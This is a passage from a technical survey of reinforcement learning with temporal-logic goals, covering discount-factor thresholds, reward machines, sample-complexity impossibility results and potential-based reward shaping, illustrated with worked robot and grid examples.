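Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the value of every policy approaches its probability of success as both factors approach 1, provided that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) approaches 0. The condition on the ratio keeps the cost of travelling small compared with the reward for arriving. If a patrol returns to the charger after n steps elsewhere, its value at the charger is

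(1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B γⁿ).

In their experiments γ_B is 0.99 and γ is 0.99999. With these values, a patrol that returns every 100 steps is worth 0.91, so the robot prefers it to a shortcut that docks permanently half the time and is worth about 0.5. A patrol that returns every 10,000 steps also meets the goal with certainty, but it is worth only 0.096, so the robot takes the shortcut. The choice changes when the patrol takes a little over 1,000 steps to return.

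The guarantee again depends on a threshold, this time for γ. Let d be the smallest nonzero difference between the success probabilities of two policies. If γ is close enough to 1 that every policy's value is within d/2 of its success probability, a policy that maximizes the reward also maximizes the probability of success. As with ζ, computing this threshold requires knowing the transition probabilities.

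Alur and colleagues show that a single discount factor γ is enough if, in each accepting state, the agent moves to an unrewarded sink with probability 1 − γ_B/γ and the reward is multiplied by γ/γ_B to compensate. The two-factor scheme is therefore equivalent to an ordinary discounted reward in a slightly altered environment.

In one experiment by Bozkurt and colleagues, a robot on a grid had to reach a safe cell and stay there without entering an unsafe one. It moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slipped sideways otherwise. The shortest route carried a 0.2 probability of entering an unsafe cell, and after 100,000 episodes the robot had learned a longer route that is almost surely safe. In another experiment, a nursery robot had to keep checking on a baby, return to its charger, notify an adult if the baby woke up, and avoid a danger zone. The robot learned a suitable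 policy for this task, whose formula gave an automaton with 47 states and a product with 940. The default discount factors were close enough to 1 in these environments, but the method provides no way to detect when they aren't.

Later work has kept the same form of guarantee. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) calls this reward widely used and advises setting both factors as close to 1 as possible. However, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) notes that learning converges slowly and can become unstable when the factors are close to 1. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves, under an assumption, that for some bound on the rewards and some discount factor, the policy that maximizes the reward is also optimal for an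 LTL goal. It describes guarantees for continuous states and actions as an open problem.

### Reward machines with no parameter to tune

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* removes the threshold by using limit-average reward and a reward machine that reads states and actions as well as labels. The earlier example of the car that should visit the petrol station exactly once shows why the machine needs memory.

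Some goals require a reward with memory even though they don't depend on how the run begins, if the same reward has to work for all transition probabilities. Suppose an agent should see a light infinitely often. One action leads with probability p to a room where the light is always on, and otherwise to failure. The agent can instead wait in a corridor, where at each step it makes a short detour past a light with probability q. At p = 1 and q = 0, only the room succeeds, so a step in the room must earn more than a step of waiting. If p drops slightly below 1 and q rises slightly above 0, the average rewards hardly change, so the room still scores higher even though trying to reach it can now fail and waiting succeeds with certainty.

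The construction is easier to follow if the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. The designer can then compute the accepting end components of the product. Giving a reward of 1 for each step inside one of these components fails, because a policy can stay inside an accepting component without ever meeting the acceptance condition. For example, suppose a robot's goal is to visit the charger infinitely often, and it can either wait in the hall or go to the charger, from which it always returns to the hall. The hall and charger together form an accepting component, so a robot that waits in the hall forever would earn the full reward.

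The solution uses *simple* accepting components, which allow exactly one action in each state. An agent that keeps to these actions visits every state of the component again and again, so it meets the goal. Every accepting component contains a simple one, which the designer can find by deleting extra actions while keeping a path to an accepting state. The designer then lists enough simple components to cover every state that belongs to one. If a state belongs to several, its prescribed action comes from the first one on the list. The machine gives a reward of 1 for each step in a covered state, but if the agent departs from the prescribed action there, the machine gives 0 forever. In the example, the robot must go to the charger whenever it is in the hall.

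Two facts prove that this reward is optimality-preserving:

- No policy earns more than its probability of success. Every run averages either 0 or 1, and it averages 1 only if it ends up following a simple component forever, in which case it meets the goal with probability 1.
- For every policy, there is another that earns at least the first one's probability of success. It copies the first policy until it reaches a covered state and then follows the prescribed actions. Every successful run reaches a covered state with probability 1, so the modified policy collects an average of 1 at least as often as the original succeeds.

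The highest average reward therefore equals the highest probability of success, and any policy that maximizes average reward also maximizes the probability of success. By the same argument, if imperfect training produces a policy within ε of the highest average reward, that policy is also within ε of the highest probability of success.

The reward does not preserve the order of the remaining policies. A robot that waits for one step before each trip to the charger meets its goal with certainty but earns 0. A robot that tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to follow the prescribed actions or wait in the hall forever succeeds only half the time but earns 0.5.

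If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine has to record them. Its memory contains the state of the automaton, the set of product transitions that have occurred so far, and a flag for whether the reward is on. It computes the simple components from the recorded transitions. The machine turns the reward off when the agent departs from a prescribed action, and turns it on again when a new transition occurs, because that transition may change the components.

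The record eventually stops changing because there are only finitely many transitions to discover. With probability 1, it then contains every possible outcome of each action that the agent keeps repeating. So if a component that the agent follows forever is accepting in the record, it is also accepting in the real environment. Both facts therefore still hold whatever the transition probabilities are, and the construction doesn't use ζ or γ.

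In the example with the light, waiting gives no reward at first, because the record contains no path from the corridor to the light and back. Once the agent has made the detour and returned, the recorded transitions form an accepting component. From then on the machine gives a reward of 1 for every step, including those spent waiting, so the average reward is 1 however rare the detours are. If q is 0, the detour never happens and the average stays at 0.

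This also explains why the result is consistent with the theorem that no label-only machine works for "infinitely often b". That theorem applies to a single machine that the designer must fix before knowing the environment, whereas the machine in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* grows with the environment's set of states and actions. Because it reads those states and actions, it can reward a step without b that lies on a route back to b.

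The machine needs only one more state than the automaton when the designer knows the possible transitions. Otherwise, it may need a state for every set of transitions, and 20 transitions have more than a million subsets. A program can store only the current set, but the best action may depend on that set, so the agent has more to learn.

A reward machine that can permanently stop giving reward also causes problems for learning. Standard algorithms for average reward, such as differential Q-learning, have guarantees for environments in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and such a machine breaks this condition. Kazemi and colleagues build reward machines that preserve it, so an agent can learn in a single run without resets. Their translation covers only goals that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, such as "infinitely often at the charger". It doesn't cover "always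 outside the stairwell" or "visit the petrol station exactly once".

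## What can be learned from samples when the goal is temporal

A learning algorithm has finitely many samples, so it usually returns a policy that is only nearly optimal for the proxy. Such a policy can fail the specification even if the proxy is optimality-preserving.

Suppose the robot's only goal is to stay out of the stairwell forever, and it gets a reward of 1 for every step outside it. With γ at 0.99, a robot that stands still in a safe hall earns 100. A robot that stands still for 1,000 steps and then drives into the stairwell earns only 0.004 less, even though it is certain to violate the specification. Waiting longer before the fall makes the difference arbitrarily small. Maximizing the reward exactly therefore meets the specification in this hall, but a policy within any positive tolerance of the maximum may still be certain to violate it.

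### Goals that jump when a probability changes slightly

Alur and colleagues trace this problem to the specification. They call a specification *robust* if small errors in the estimated transition probabilities cause only a small loss. Formally, for every environment and every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that if every estimated probability is within δ of the true one, then any policy optimal in the estimated environment is within ε of optimal in the true one.

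Safety goals are not robust to small errors in estimated transition probabilities. Suppose the robot stands on a landing above the stairwell. It can stay there or try to jump to a ledge that is safe forever. In the true environment, the landing always holds and the jump always fails, so the robot should stay. In the estimated environment, the landing gives way with probability δ at each step and the jump succeeds with probability δ. A robot that stays there forever would eventually fall with probability 1, so the best policy in the estimated environment is to jump at once. For every δ above zero, however small, that policy is certain to fail in the true environment.

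Discounted rewards are robust. With a reward of 1 per safe step and γ at 0.99, staying is worth 100 if the landing always holds and 91 if it gives way with probability 0.001 per step. Jumping is worth about 1 in both cases, so the robot stays in both, which is the wrong choice for the safety goal when the landing can give way. Limit-average reward, like the safety goal, is not robust, because the average for staying drops from 1 to 0 when the landing can give way.

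This mismatch limits what a translation can do, even one that changes the environment by adding memory or random jumps to a sink. Alur and colleagues call such a translation *step-wise* if the designer can build it without knowing the transition probabilities, and each step of the new environment uses at most one step of the original. They prove that no step-wise reduction from safety goals to discounted reward is robust. The landing gives the proof:

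1. The two versions of the landing have the same states, actions and labels, so the designer builds the same proxy for both. The transition probabilities of the two new environments also differ by at most δ.
2. Fix a tolerance ε below 1. If the reduction is robust, there is an ε′ such that every policy within ε′ of the best proxy value in the true environment stays safe there with probability at least 1 − ε.
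3. Since discounted reward is robust, a small enough δ ensures that any policy that maximizes the proxy in the estimated environment is within ε′ of the best proxy value in the true one. By step 2, this policy stays safe in the true environment with probability at least 1 − ε.
4. A robust reduction also preserves the optimum, so the same policy must be optimal for safety in the estimated environment. It therefore jumps at once, and in the true environment it falls with certainty, which contradicts step 3.

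The argument also works if each new step takes at most a fixed number of original steps. Alur and colleagues leave open the case with no such limit, and note that simulating a single step could then take arbitrarily long.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives a robust reduction to reward machines. This is consistent with the theorem because the reduction uses limit-average reward. But the same difficulty arises when an algorithm has to learn a policy with near-optimal average reward from samples.

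### No number of samples fixed in advance is enough

The standard guarantee for learning from samples is *probably approximately correct* (PAC). The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability, then uses them, along with the formula and the number of states and actions, to compute a number N. After N samples, the algorithm must return a policy within ε of optimal, except with the chosen failure probability. N cannot depend on the transition probabilities, because the designer doesn't know them. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted reward.

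Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for safety goals, whether or not it uses rewards. In their version of the definition, the algorithm keeps producing policies, and at most N of them may be more than ε below the optimum. Suppose a robot can stay in room A or move permanently to room B. In one environment, the floor of A always holds and the floor of B gives way with probability δ at each step. In the other, the rooms are swapped. Each environment has a policy that stays safe forever, but for ε below 1/2, no policy is within ε of optimal in both.

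Suppose an algorithm has a failure probability of 0.1, and choose δ so small that the first 2N + 1 samples contain no collapse with probability at least 0.9. For N = 10,000, δ = 0.000005 is small enough. In each environment, with probability at least 0.8, no collapse occurs in these samples and most of the algorithm's first 2N + 1 policies are nearly optimal. But samples without a collapse look the same in both environments. On those samples, most of the algorithm's policies would have to favour room A with probability at least 0.8 and room B with probability at least 0.8, which is impossible.

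Yang, Littman and Carbin prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) that an LTL formula has a PAC algorithm exactly when it is *finitary*, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies the formula. "At the charger within 100 steps" is finitary, but "eventually at the charger" and "always outside the stairwell" are not.

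Their proof also uses two environments that look alike, and it gives a lower bound on the number of samples. Imagine a hall with two stiff doors, one leading to the charger and the other to the stairwell. Each attempt opens the chosen door with probability p and otherwise leaves the robot in the hall. The best policy is to keep trying the charger's door, which succeeds with certainty, but the robot doesn't know which door that is. Until a door opens, its samples contain no information about this. After N attempts, the probability that no door has opened is (1 − p)^N, and in that case the algorithm fails at least half the time in one of the two environments. To keep the failure probability below η, it therefore needs

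N ≥ log(2η) / log(1 − p).

For η = 0.1, the bound is 161 samples at p = 0.01 and about 1.6 million at p = 0.000001. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples N is enough. The bound holds even if the algorithm can sample any action in any state.

The same environments, with suitable labels, work for every other non-finitary formula. Each such formula has a run that repeats some sequence of labels forever, and after any number of repetitions, one particular change of course would reverse whether the run satisfies the formula. Yang and colleagues assign the labels so that one door leads to a run that satisfies the formula and the other to a run that violates it.

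They also ran existing algorithms, including those of Hahn and colleagues and Bozkurt and colleagues, on the two-door problem with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed to get within 0.1 of the optimum nine times in ten rose steeply as p fell.

The algorithm of Bozkurt and colleagues maximizes a proxy that has a PAC guarantee. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that an objective is PAC-learnable if, for each ε, there is some H such that the first H steps of a run determine its value to within ε. Discounted reward with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1 meets this condition, because everything after the first 917 steps adds at most 0.01. Bozkurt and colleagues' proxy, which uses two discount factors, also meets it when both are fixed below 1. But the guarantee covers only the proxy, which still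 favours the risky shortcut if the patrol is slow enough.

A designer can also switch to a finitary goal, such as "reach the charger within 20 steps". This makes a PAC guarantee possible, but a deadline can cause the same mistake as discounting. If the safe route takes 30 steps and the risky one takes two, the robot takes the risky route.

### Guarantees that need a bound on the smallest probability

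The impossibility proofs rely on transitions that are possible but arbitrarily rare. If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, then a door that can open has at most a 1% chance of staying shut through 459 attempts. Repeating this test for every action shows which transitions are possible, and therefore which end components are accepting. The remaining task is to maximize the probability of reaching one of them.

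Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, work out how many samples are needed to learn a near-optimal policy for "infinitely often" goals. If the algorithm can sample any action in any state, it needs about 1/p + B/ε² samples of each state-action pair, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here p is a lower bound on certain nonzero transition probabilities, and B is an upper bound on the expected time before the agent settles in a part of the environment that it never leaves. Reducing the error tolerance ε by a factor of ten multiplies only the second term, by 100.

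They also prove a nearly matching lower bound, so the 1/p term is unavoidable even for a designer who knows B. In the earlier example of the corridor and the light, an agent that waits in the corridor has already settled, so B can be small, but finding out whether the detour past the light ever happens still takes about 1/q samples. For "eventually" goals, B/ε² samples are enough. This agrees with the lower bound for the two doors, because a robot that keeps trying one door stays in the hall for 1/p steps on average, so B is at least 1/p.

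Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, also assume a known bound, but they limit the total regret of the policies used across all episodes during learning. Their algorithm first finds the possible transitions and turns the LTL goal into one of reaching some states while avoiding others. In each episode, it computes a range for every transition probability from the data and follows the policy that is best under the most favourable values in those ranges. It also resets the robot after a set deadline, since a run that never reaches the goal might otherwise never end.

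At a confidence level the designer chooses, total regret after K episodes grows no faster than √K, ignoring other factors. The average regret per episode therefore approaches zero, and halving the bound on it takes about four times as many episodes. The bound holds after any finite number of episodes, so the designer can stop once the average is small enough. In a grid environment, the algorithm converged in fewer episodes than an earlier PAC algorithm.

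A robot can have a small average regret and still never stop making mistakes. If it fails with certainty in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and acts optimally in all others, its total regret over K episodes is at most √K. Palasamudram and colleagues raise this objection and aim for a guarantee that excludes such behaviour.

### Convergence without a known bound

Even without a known bound on the transition probabilities, an algorithm can be certain to find an optimal policy eventually. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves this by combining its reward machines with a sequence of discounted problems. In round k, the algorithm sets γ to 1 − 1/k and runs a PAC algorithm for discounted reward with a tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k².

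The failure probabilities add up to about 1.64, so the expected number of failed rounds is finite, and with probability 1 the failures eventually stop. If a policy's average reward is lower than the best by Δ, its discounted reward is lower by about Δ/(1 − γ) = kΔ, apart from a bounded term. This gap grows with k while the tolerance shrinks, so once the failures have stopped, the tolerance eventually excludes the policy. Only finitely many policies choose one fixed action in each state, so after some round only those with the best average are left.

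With probability 1, therefore, every policy the algorithm returns after some round maximizes the average reward, and so also the probability of meeting the LTL goal. A sequence of γ values that approaches 1 eventually works in each environment, although no single γ below 1 works in all of them. The number of rounds needed depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the designer cannot tell when the algorithm has reached the point after which all its policies are optimal.

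Palasamudram and colleagues reach a similar result for "eventually" goals without using rewards. At each stage k, their algorithm sets its guess for the smallest transition probability, its tolerance and its allowed failure probability to 1/2^k. It runs the environment many times, counts the transitions, and computes lower and upper bounds on the best probability of success from each state. It concludes that a set of states has no exit only after enough attempts that an exit with the guessed probability would almost certainly have appeared. It then returns a policy based on the upper bounds.

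The proof has three parts:

1. Once the guess is no higher than the true smallest probability, the policy from stage k is within 1/2^k of optimal, except with probability 1/2^k.
2. The algorithm considers only policies that choose one fixed action in each state. There are finitely many of these, so the best value exceeds the next best by some gap. Once 1/2^k is below this gap, a policy within 1/2^k of optimal must be exactly optimal.
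3. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

If the smallest probability is 0.01 and the gap is 0.1, the first condition holds from stage 7 and the second from stage 4. The probability that any stage from stage 7 onwards returns a suboptimal policy is then at most 1/128 + 1/256 + …, which equals 1/64.

The earlier theorem gives a finite round after which every policy is optimal, although Palasamudram and colleagues describe the result as convergence in value only. They add an expression for the stage at which this happens, in terms of the environment's smallest probability and the gap. They also prove a lower bound on the gap, but it is extremely small. For four states, two actions and probabilities that are multiples of one tenth, the bound is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴, and the tolerance doesn't get that small until stage 78.

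In practice, good policies appeared much sooner. Palasamudram and colleagues ran the algorithm ten times on each of nine standard benchmarks with 7 to 27,766 states. The policy converged at stage 2 in the median benchmark and at stage 7 in the slowest. Its success probability was within about 0.01 of the best achievable on all nine, although on one of them the best achievable is 0, which every policy matches. Convergence took from 55 to 569 million samples.

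These runs do not test the theorem, because it requires an "astronomically large" number of simulations and the implementation used far fewer. Even with the full number, the theorem would guarantee only that the policy at stage 2 is within 1/4 of optimal with probability 3/4, provided no possible transition has a probability below 1/4. On a benchmark about philosophers who share forks, the policy was already optimal at stage 2, but the lower and upper bounds on its success probability began to converge only around stage 16. A designer who did not know the best achievable probability in advance would have had to keep the algorithm running long after it had found the right policy.

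## Potential-based shaping

A robot rewarded only for reaching the charger learns nothing useful until it first gets there, which may take a very long time by random exploration. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress, which is called *reward shaping*. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm did this for an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. It learned to ride in circles, because it collected the progress reward again on every lap. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) lists similar failures, including a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball that learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

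Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that rules out such failures. The designer chooses a function Φ of states, called the *potential*, which might be higher the closer the robot is to the charger. Each step from s to s′ then earns an additional

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential-based shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged when reward is discounted. This holds for any bounded potential and any transition probabilities.

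### Why the extra rewards cancel

If a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later state. After T steps, only γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. As T grows, γ^TΦ(s_T) goes to 0 because γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded.

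Every policy's expected return from a state s therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s). The value Q*(s, a) of taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards also changes by −Φ(s) for every action a, so the best action in s doesn't change.

Shaping also preserves the order of all the other policies, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. It preserves the differences in return between policies too. If training ends with a policy whose shaped return is 0.5 below the best, its true return is also 0.5 below the best.

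Shaping rewards cancel over a loop between two states A and B. Let γ be 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1. The step from A to B gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the step back gives 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. Since the second reward comes one step later, a loop that starts at A gives a discounted total of 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. Going from A to B and staying there also gives a total of 0, because each step spent at B gives −0.1, and these rewards, discounted to the arrival at B, sum to −1, the negative of B's potential.

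Now suppose the designer gives a bonus of 0.9 for each step from A to B and no penalty for the step back. An agent that loops forever gets a discounted return of 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.7. That is more than a one-off reward of 4 for going from A to the goal, so the agent never goes there. Leaving the factor γ out of the formula for F causes a milder version of this problem. The two steps then give rewards of 1 and −1, so each loop has a discounted total of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

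### Shaping as a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that shaping has the same effect on learning as changing the initial Q-value estimates. Suppose one Q-learning agent gets the shaping rewards and starts with all its estimates at 0. Another gets no shaping rewards, but its estimate for each action in state s starts at Φ(s). If both have the same experience, the second agent's estimates always exceed the first's by Φ(s).

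To see why, let Q be the first agent's estimates and r the true reward for a step. The error that drives the second agent's update is

r + γ[max Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

Rearranging this gives r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a), which is the first agent's error, including the shaping reward. Both agents therefore make the same update, and the gap between their estimates stays at Φ(s). They also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, as Q-learning agents usually do.

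A potential is thus a first guess at the value of each state, but even the ideal guess, the optimal value function, doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko used it as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid, where an optimal step has a shaped reward of 0 and any other step has a lower one. An agent whose value estimates started at 0 learned quickly, but agents that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 training steps. When the estimates start too high, every action looks worse once the agent has tried it, so the agent has to try all of them, possibly many times. If they start too low, a bad action can look better than the untried ones, and the agent keeps repeating it.

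### What the converse rules out

The potential form is also necessary, in a limited sense. According to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, for every extra reward F without this form, there are some transition probabilities and some true reward for which adding F changes the optimal policy. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also preserves the optimal policy.

A small construction shows why. Let e be a final state in which the agent gets no more rewards of any kind. If F has the potential form, going from s to e by way of s′ always earns the same extra reward as going there directly:

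F(s, s′) + γF(s′, e) = F(s, e).

Conversely, if this equation holds for all s and s′, then F has the potential form with Φ(s) = −F(s, e). Suppose it fails for some pair, and let Δ be the left side minus the right. If Δ is positive, we can build an environment in which the direct step has a true reward of Δ/2 and the detour has a true reward of 0. F adds Δ more to the detour than to the direct step, which reverses their ranking. If Δ is negative, the same argument works with the two routes swapped. For the plain bonus of 0.9, Δ is 0.9, so the agent gives up a direct exit with a true reward of 0.45 for a detour through B with a true reward of 0.

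The same bonus can be harmless in another environment. If going from A to the goal gives a reward of G, looping once before going there gives 0.9 + 0.81G, which is less than G whenever G is above about 4.74. If G is 5, for example, the agent goes straight to the goal.

Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that people sometimes misread the converse as ruling out every other useful shaping reward. A designer who knows the environment has more freedom, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task.

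### When the episode ends

The proof relies on γ^TΦ(s_T) vanishing as T grows. In most training, episodes end after finitely many steps, so this term remains. The agent's actions affect where the episode ends, and therefore how large the term is.

Suppose a robot on the ground floor (floor 0) has to find a charger on floor 1, and the designer uses the floor number as the potential to encourage it to take the lift. The lift can take the robot to floor 1, where it gets a reward of 1, or to the roof on floor 3, where it gets nothing. Either way, the episode ends after this one step. With γ = 0.9, the shaped return is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 for the charger and 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for the roof, so the robot learns to go to the roof. This happens because the episode ends before the robot loses what it gained from the potential. If the episode continued indefinitely, each further step on the roof would add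 a shaping reward of 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3, and the discounted sum of these penalties would cancel the 2.7.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) repairs the theorem by setting the potential to 0 at the end of every episode. The shaped returns are then 1 for the charger and 0 for the roof. Müller and Kudenko add that designers must also set the potential to 0 when a time limit cuts an episode short.

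The same condition applies to adding a constant c to every reward, which is equivalent to shaping with the constant potential −c/(1 − γ). In runs that never end, this doesn't change which policies are best, because every policy gains c/(1 − γ). But in episodic tasks, if c is positive, the agent can gain more by making the episode longer. With c = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, a robot that collects a reward of 1 and ends the episode on its first step earns 1.2, while one that wanders around forever earns 2.

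### Potentials that depend on actions or time

A designer sometimes wants to recommend actions as well as states. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended shaping to potentials Φ(s, a), with the extra reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action. The extra rewards still cancel along a run, but each action's value changes by −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions.

For example, suppose going left is truly worth 1 and going right 0.8, and the designer correctly favors left by giving it a potential of 0.5 and right a potential of 0. The shaped values are 0.5 for left and 0.8 for right, so an agent that picks the higher one goes right. The agent must add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates before comparing them, which restores the values of 1 and 0.8.

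Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that a potential may also change during learning. The extra reward for a step from time t to t + 1 is then

γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s).

The terms cancel because the agent gains a state's potential on arriving and loses the same potential on leaving. Every policy's return therefore still changes by the same amount, −Φ₀(s₀), provided the potentials are bounded and those at the end of an episode are 0. The cancellation can fail if the designer changes a state's potential between the agent's arrival and the subtraction for its departure. For example, if B has a potential of 1 when the agent arrives and the designer lowers it to 0 before subtracting it, the agent gains a net 0.9 on each loop.

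Bahrpeyma examines whether this guarantee holds in current training systems, many of which store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. If the system keeps a step's old departure potential but recalculates its arrival potential with a newer version of Φ, the terms no longer cancel and the theorem doesn't apply. Recalculating both with the current Φ gives a valid fixed-potential problem at that moment. But each revision of Φ changes the problem the agent is learning to solve, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will converge.

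Bahrpeyma also separates potentials that follow a schedule from those that depend on the agent's value estimates or stored experience. For scheduled potentials, adding time to the state is enough for the guarantee. For the others, the state would also have to include the agent's internal quantities, and a guarantee for that enlarged process doesn't imply that the optimal policies of the original environment are unchanged.

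Bahrpeyma describes a weaker guarantee from Lidayan and colleagues (2025) for potentials that depend on the agent's history and only rise during training, up to some bound. Because of the bound, any remaining rise eventually becomes too small to matter. For every ε > 0, there is a point in training after which the policy's true return is within ε of the optimum.

### Advice that changes the optimal policy

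Writing a good potential can be hard, and it is often easier to reward individual moves directly. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that accepts such advice in any form and learns a potential from it. The potential Φ(s, a) starts at 0, and the agent updates it as if it were the value function for the *negative* of the advice reward. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −(advice reward) + γΦ(s′, a′)

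on average, so the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice reward. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the advice could not change the optimal policy. In their proof, each action's value changes by −Φ₀(s, a), which is 0, so the agent has nothing to add back.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error. The shift at time t is −Φ_t(s, a), which uses the current potential instead of the initial one, so the original claim is correct only for the first action of a run. Once Φ has settled, the agent in effect maximizes the sum of the true and advice rewards, so bad advice can change which policy is best.

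An experiment tested this on a two-by-two grid, where entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A deliberately bad adviser adds a reward of 1 for each move away from the goal. From a cell next to the goal, the agent gets 1 immediately for retreating and can still reach the goal later. The agent did not learn the optimal policy, and more exploration early in training didn't help.

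Adding Φ_t(s, a) back before choosing an action restores the guarantee, and in the experiments this agent found the optimal policy despite the bad advice. But when the advice was good, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one without any advice. Good advice keeps lowering Φ for the recommended actions. The correction uses the latest, most negative values of Φ, while the agent's estimates still reflect shaping rewards computed from earlier values, so the agent undervalues the recommended actions.

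Behboudian and colleagues' own method, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), does not change the reward. The agent learns the true values Q and the advice values Φ separately and picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a). The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 during training. After that, the agent picks actions using Q alone, so the advice does not affect which policy it converges to.

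With good advice, PIES learned faster than an agent without advice on a 20-by-20 grid and on a task of balancing a pole on a cart. On the small grid, it also found the optimal policy with the bad adviser. However, Behboudian and colleagues chose how quickly to lower ξ based on the quality of the advice, which a designer usually doesn't know in advance. On the small grid, ξ reached 0 after about 5 episodes with the bad adviser and 50 with the good one.

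### Bonuses for exploration

Many agents get a bonus for visiting states that are new or hard to predict, and this bonus can become their main source of reward. In one experiment, an agent with a bonus for unpredictable observations stopped to watch a screen that showed random images. The bonus usually depends on the agent's whole training history, so a fixed potential cannot represent it.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta et al., 2024) extends the cancellation argument to potentials that can depend on anything. In an episode of N steps, shaping changes the value of an action at time t by the expected value of γ^(N−t)Φ_N − Φ_t. The optimal policies stay the same if this quantity doesn't depend on the action. One way to ensure this is to set Φ_N to 0 and make Φ_t independent of the action. Another is to let both terms depend on the action in ways that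 cancel.

Their method uses the second option. The agent gets its bonuses during the episode and loses all of them on the last step, with an adjustment for discounting. If γ is 0.9 and the agent earned a bonus of 1 on step 0, the deduction on step 10 is 1/0.9¹⁰, or about 2.87, which discounts to exactly 1 at step 0. The method requires that a bonus not depend on actions the agent takes after receiving it. This excludes most "empowerment" bonuses, which reward the agent for having many options in the future.

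The longer paper by Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues generalizes this to any scheme that deducts each bonus exactly once, either when it is given or later. For example, the agent can lose each bonus after a delay of D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. A delay of 0 means no shaping. In two kinds of small grid environment, these methods kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and sometimes sped up training.

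Bonuses are harder to cancel in long episodes because the required deduction grows with the delay. With γ at 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps takes a deduction of about 23,000. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. End-of-episode deductions, delayed deductions and PIES did no better than the unmodified exploration bonus, even though that bonus can change the optimal policy.

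Their new method, ADOPS, drops the requirement that shaping add the same amount to every action. Shaping preserves the optimal policies as long as the best actions stay tied with one another and every other action stays below them. Suppose the best action in some state has a true value of 1 and will bring future bonuses worth 0.2, for a total of 1.2. A second action has a true value of 0.6. If its bonuses are worth 0.3, its total is 0.9 and ADOPS leaves the bonuses unchanged. If they are worth 0.8, its total is 1.4, so ADOPS cuts the bonus by slightly more than 0.2. Potential-based shaping would not allow even the first case, because the second action gets 0.1 more in bonuses than the best action.

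On Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPS outperformed both the unmodified bonus and the earlier methods. The comparison with the unmodified bonus matters most because it shows that an agent can keep the benefit of exploration without giving up the guarantee. But the ideal version of ADOPS needs the true optimal values, whereas the practical version uses the agent's estimates. Bahrpeyma points out that the practical guarantee also assumes training settles on stable policies.

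### Shaping on top of an automaton reward

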